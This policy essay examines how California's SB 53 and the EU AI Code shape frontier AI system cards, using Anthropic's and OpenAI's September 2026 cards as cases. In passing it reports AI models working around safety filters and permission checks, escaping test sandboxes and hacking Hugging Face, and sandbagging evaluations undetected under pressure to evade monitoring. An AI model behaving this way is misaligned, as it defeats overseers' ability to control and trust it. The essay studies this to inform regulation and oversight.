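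In July 2025, Stelling, Yang and colleagues published *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, which compares the third draft of the Code with the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. They searched model cards, safety frameworks and similar documents for passages relevant to each safety and security measure, and for most measures they found them from at least five companies.

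Much of the Code was therefore familiar to the industry before anyone signed it. But five companies would be only 38% of a group of thirteen, and "most of the measures" could leave almost half with relevant passages from fewer than five companies. A relevant passage could also be just a promise. A company's statement in its framework that it would let outsiders test its models counted, even if none had. Stelling and colleagues didn't intend the mapping to judge legal compliance.

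Reports from the same period fell short of the promises. Reed and colleagues scored three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, and even the best-documented tests fully or partly met only about half of the applicable criteria.

### Two system cards from September 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each released a major model in the first week of September 2026, eight months after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two configurations of one model. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for vetted customers. OpenAI's card covers GPT-6 Astra. Both companies signed the full EU Code and had published system cards for years, so their cards are probably among the better examples of current practice. They are a poor guide to reports from a company such as Meta, which didn't sign.

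The numbers in brackets are sections of the cards.

| What a reader might look for | Anthropic, September 1 | OpenAI, September 3 |
|---|---|---|
| California: risk assessments | Yes, threat by threat (2.1.2) | Yes, including Critical for cybersecurity (1) |
| California: results | Yes, with scores and expert ratings (2.2) | Yes, with scores and some corrections for refusals |
| California: role of outside evaluators | Yes; Anthropic ran most tests itself (1.5) | Yes; SecureBio tested biology and Gray Swan tested attacks through planted instructions (5.2) |
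| California: other steps under the framework | Yes, including filters, access controls and a bug bounty (2.1.2.1) | Yes, including encryption and monitoring of internal use (3) |
| Elicitation detail | Partly; tools for the expert exercises, but no token budget for the virology scores | Partly; results by number of attempts for some attacks (5.1.2) |
| Results before and after safeguards | Partly; biology scores with few or no safeguards, and separate attacks on the cyber safeguards (3.5) | Partly; many tests left out the filters that customers face (4.1.1, 5.1) |
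| Outside findings | Yes, including a partner's report of a sandbox escape (6.2.2) | Yes, including SecureBio's biology results |
| Explained redactions | No redactions marked in the expert exercises or virology results | OpenAI withheld the names of vulnerable products and the attack methods |

Both companies publish far more than the four vague sentences that might satisfy SB 53. The attorney general would have trouble arguing that either card lacks one of the four required summaries, although OpenAI bases its main ratings on its Preparedness Framework rather than the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote for the law.

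The seven basic facts California requires are also easy to find in Anthropic's card. Section 1.1 includes the sentence "Claude outputs text only", and section 1.3 links to the usage policy and a support page. In the entry on languages, Anthropic describes Claude as multilingual and notes that quality varies by language, but doesn't list the supported languages.

Anthropic's card covers chemical and biological weapons at length but has no separate section on nuclear or radiological weapons. This may be a gap, since California's definition of catastrophic risk and the EU's list of systemic risks both include them. Anthropic may cover them in its confidential Model Report, or it may consider them less urgent because building them requires materials that a model can't supply. The card would be clearer if it explained the omission.

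### Results that a cautious lawyer might have cut

Anthropic reported several concerning results in its biology chapter. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that the company considers notable. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221.

The human studies were less clear. Experts rated how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). Biology experts gave a median rating of 2. Two chemistry experts compared the model's help to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, but a third rated it 0. Reporting the chemistry ratings separately was useful because an average would have hidden this large disagreement.

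Another exercise tested whether generalists with AI could replace rare specialists. Five teams, each with a PhD-level biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

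This bears directly on Anthropic's higher biology threshold, which concerns whether a model can stand in for scarce experts. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5.1 hadn't crossed it, mainly because the model had few original ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that only experts would catch. That may well be right. Only five teams took part, and all of them used a model, so the exercise can't show how much the model contributed. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it, but that is only their opinion. Readers who disagree with Anthropic's conclusion do have evidence they can use to dispute it.

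Anthropic's handling of another result is less satisfying. In a test of automated influence campaigns, a helpful-only version scored in the range associated with the company's second tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Both criticisms are fair, but the company knew about the simulated people before it ran the test. Because Anthropic didn't publish beforehand what each range of scores would mean, as STREAM recommends, readers can't tell whether it would also have called a low score inconclusive.

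The card's summary also reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions during internal use. A count next to the percentage would be more informative, because a rate below 0.01% could still mean almost 1,000 cases in ten million completions.

A statement about AI research is harder to judge. Anthropic wrote in its September card that it did "not observe a sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its progress and that this risk was "not applicable" to Mythos 5.1. The private version of its August risk report, which METR reviewed, had called it plausible that the company exceeded a factor of 2 overall. The two statements can both be true, because an acceleration can be real without being sustained, caused by AI, or clearly observed. But "not applicable" is much more confident than the wording in the private report,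 and readers of the card could not have known about the doubt.

### Which version scored 0.58?

Even in a card of more than 200 pages, it can be hard to tell which version of a model the developer tested. Anthropic promises to state this clearly throughout, and usually does, but its descriptions of Mythos 5.1 are not quite consistent. In the executive summary, Anthropic says Mythos has "more permissive safeguards" than Fable, but in section 1.4 it says Mythos has "no safeguards".

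The biology chapter has a similar problem. Section 2.1.2 states that all the evaluations "in this section" used the final copy of Mythos 5.1, but Section 2.2.1 says that several scores come from an earlier helpful-only copy because refusals were lowering the results. Refusals affected the virology test, so its score of 0.58 could come from either copy.

This looks like careless drafting. "No safeguards" may mean that Mythos lacks the extra filters that Fable has, and "this section" may refer to a shorter passage than it seems to. The confusion didn't affect Anthropic's decision, since the company already treats the model as able to help make known weapons. But for a model close to a threshold, testing a helpful-only copy instead of one that refuses could change the outcome. Anthropic could fix the problem by printing the version tested next to each score.

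The virology test also shows why a score is hard to compare with earlier ones. Anthropic had updated the test to support newer models' reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter, which seems reasonable. Because it published both sets of scores, readers can see that a gap of 0.03 or 0.04 on this test is weak evidence that one model is better.

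### Six updates in 26 days

OpenAI published its card for Astra on September 3 and had added six entries to the dated change log at the start of the card by September 29. The log is close to what the EU Code requires for updates to a Model Report, and it makes later changes much easier to spot.

Some entries concern how far readers should trust the results. On September 9, OpenAI clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model. This matters because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training without behaving well elsewhere. OpenAI added that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable. For its first six days, the card gave the scores without these explanations.

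On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, because it had configured the test wrongly. The log includes neither the old scores nor the new ones. In another entry, OpenAI said it had removed a model comparison chart "to reduce confusion". Readers now need a copy of the first version to judge whether the chart was confusing. Companies could solve this by keeping every version online.

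In the remaining entries, OpenAI added appendices to the card for two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and then for "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. California requires a transparency report for each new model, and an appendix can serve as one if it contains the required information. The agents use an existing model, and the state laws probably don't require a new report for that kind of change, so OpenAI seems to have gone further than California required. The EU Code may have required an update, because it covers new ways of using a model.

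In the card, OpenAI explains two other conditions that are easy to miss. Its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, so a comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol may not use the version of Sol that customers got at launch. OpenAI also ran its main tests of refusals and jailbreaks (attempts to get past refusals) without the filters that protect the finished product. The model tested had refusal training, so it differed from both the helpful-only version and the filtered product that customers use.

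OpenAI also disclosed that when its researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. OpenAI hasn't reported that Astra did this on its own in the biology or cyber tests, but the finding is a good reason to be suspicious of a surprisingly low score. A developer that wanted its scores to look solid might have left it out.

### Has anyone checked compliance?

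No systematic review seems to have compared the 2026 system cards with SB 53's list of required contents. The Future of Life Institute's summer index and similar exercises mostly grade companies' safety practices and frameworks. A reviewer could fairly easily check whether each card contains the seven facts and four summaries. Checking whether the summaries omit an important result would be much harder, because the reviewer would need the company's internal records.

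No developer appears to have published a separate document called a summary of its EU Model Report. The Code requires a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce risk, so the absence of one isn't evidence of a violation. A system card may also serve as the summary. Anthropic's system card covers biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, and names Anthropic Ireland as the provider of its models in Europe. But readers can't tell whether the card matches the confidential report, or which results appear only in the report.

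*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted this difficulty, arguing that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first year has mostly borne this out. The public has learned of possible problems from a watchdog group, the companies themselves and an evaluator that Anthropic invited in.

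### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which had a system card, and treated it as having High cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. In the best-known allegation under SB 53, the Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

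OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law, Fortune reported. It considered the framework's wording ambiguous, and read it as requiring those safeguards only for a model that had High cyber capability and could also work autonomously for long periods. It didn't believe GPT-5.3-Codex could work autonomously for that long.

The dispute matters because a large developer in California breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own published framework, and it is unclear whose reading counts when the framework has two plausible meanings. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. They could reasonably treat safety frameworks the same way, because otherwise a company could protect itself by writing vaguely. But courts are usually reluctant to penalise someone for breaking an unclear rule. A company could avoid the problem by correcting the wording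 before a release instead of explaining it afterwards.

The Midas Project could support its complaint only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the model's rating. The same complaint might be harder to bring now, because OpenAI has since written a separate framework for its legal duties.

California's attorney general doesn't appear to have brought a case over GPT-5.3-Codex or any other alleged violation of SB 53. An investigation could be under way in private. New York and Illinois can't yet enforce their own reporting duties, which begin in January 2027.

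### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

The clearest gap in SB 53 appeared in July, when two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days. None of these incidents triggered California's disclosure rules, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). The public learned of the first break-in because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

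SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The only other kind is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company that injures nobody doesn't clearly fit either description. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers it a mistake that SB 53 didn't cover the hack, according to Pho (2026), *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

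On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. The proposal would require developers to monitor these models for serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had once opposed SB 53, and Constantin describes the company as the first major lab to call for changes to the law.

OpenAI would define a serious incident narrowly: the model would have to act in a way that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. The following examples, of which only the last is real, show what this would cover:

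| What a model does during testing | Does it meet OpenAI's definition? |
|---|---|
| Breaks into another company's server and copies customer records | Yes |
| Escapes its test environment but stays on the developer's own network | No, because no third party is involved |
| Gets into a hospital's system and deletes files without reading them | Doubtful, because the files may stay confidential |
| Reads files outside its environment while a partner tests it, as Mythos 5.1 did | Perhaps, if the partner owned the system and the files were confidential |

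The second example is a weak point. A model that escapes onto its developer's network has shown much the same ability as one that reaches Hugging Face, and a regulator would want to know about the escape before the model gets further. The third example could do more damage than the first.

The proposal might require few changes at OpenAI, which introduced strict controls on training and testing after the hack and now monitors all internal use of Astra with tools. A legal duty would make rivals that haven't done this take similar steps. The proposal could still be a good one, since rules often start from what the most careful company already does, and OpenAI became careful only after a serious failure.

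The amendments wouldn't add any results to the transparency report, but the July incidents still affected the September cards. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. OpenAI described the new controls on its internal work. An incident in testing can reveal more about a model than a planned evaluation, so a reporting rule that covers only assessments under a framework may leave out some of the best evidence.

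### The Commission's next step

The European Commission has gone further than any American state, but its action so far is limited. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) covered a report in October that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. The Commission is still assessing the companies' replies to its questions and hasn't confirmed Bloomberg's report that formal investigations may follow.

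According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission asked whether the break-ins had affected any organisations based in the EU, and it could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That treatment is legally contested because the AI Act exempts research. Stanciuc explains that both details matter for reporting.

If the Commission succeeds with this theory, developers will have to assess the risks of testing a model as well as those of selling it. They wouldn't automatically have to file more Model Reports, since a report is due only when a model reaches the market. If a company later sells a model that escaped during a cyber evaluation, the record of the escape should go into the Model Report under the "all results" clause, because it would be relevant to understanding the model's risks. If the company never sells the model, the AI Office would have to learn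 about the escape some other way.

### What California still has to decide

Two think-tank reports from autumn 2026 support the basic approach of the state laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policies. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies can verify what they claim.

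California officials don't automatically see the evidence behind a transparency report, so the second half of that description is generous. ARI's criticism describes more accurately how the law works for evaluation results. Ziosi acknowledges that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. The state will also need a response to AI that fully automates AI research.

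The Carnegie report identifies three early choices for California: which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. The level of detail matters most for evaluation reports, because a vague framework leads to vague summaries. Unless the legislature changes the law, developers will decide how much detail to include, subject to what the attorney general is willing to challenge.

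Since working on the Carnegie report, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives developers' confidential risk summaries, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The report discloses all three moves, and they don't discredit its conclusions. But they suggest another problem with verification, which is that few people have the relevant expertise and regulators may often have to check the work of former colleagues.

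### How much did the laws change?

The effect of the laws is hard to isolate because much else changed between spring 2025 and autumn 2026. Models became much more capable, researchers published STREAM, companies signed the EU Code, and several models broke out of their test environments. No group of similar developers was unaffected by these changes, so the regulated companies have no comparison group.

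The legislatures also chose requirements that were unlikely to change much at the leading companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding had failed, while more modest ones that matched industry practice had become law. Leading developers were already publishing system cards and safety frameworks and working with outside testers before any of these laws took effect.

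Some changes do seem to have been made to comply with the law. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate compliance frameworks. Anthropic now assesses biological risks against both its voluntary policy and its compliance framework, and says it engages outside evaluators as part of the latter. Companies probably state that a well-known chatbot produces only text because a rule requires it, although older model cards sometimes included such facts too. The EU Code may also partly explain the manipulation result, since it covers that risk and California's law doesn't.

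Other improvements probably have different causes. Anthropic reported human scores on the virology test without a margin of error in spring 2025 and with one in September 2026. No state law mentions margins of error, so general progress in reporting or pressure from researchers more likely explains the change. OpenAI attributes its safeguards for internal use to its Preparedness Framework and the Hugging Face incident.

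The laws may have had more effect on companies that were reporting less. xAI released its flagship Grok 4 without a safety report, but in 2026 it published a system card even for a smaller update, Grok 4.20. SB 53 is a plausible reason for the change, though xAI had already published a late card for Grok 4 before Newsom signed the law.
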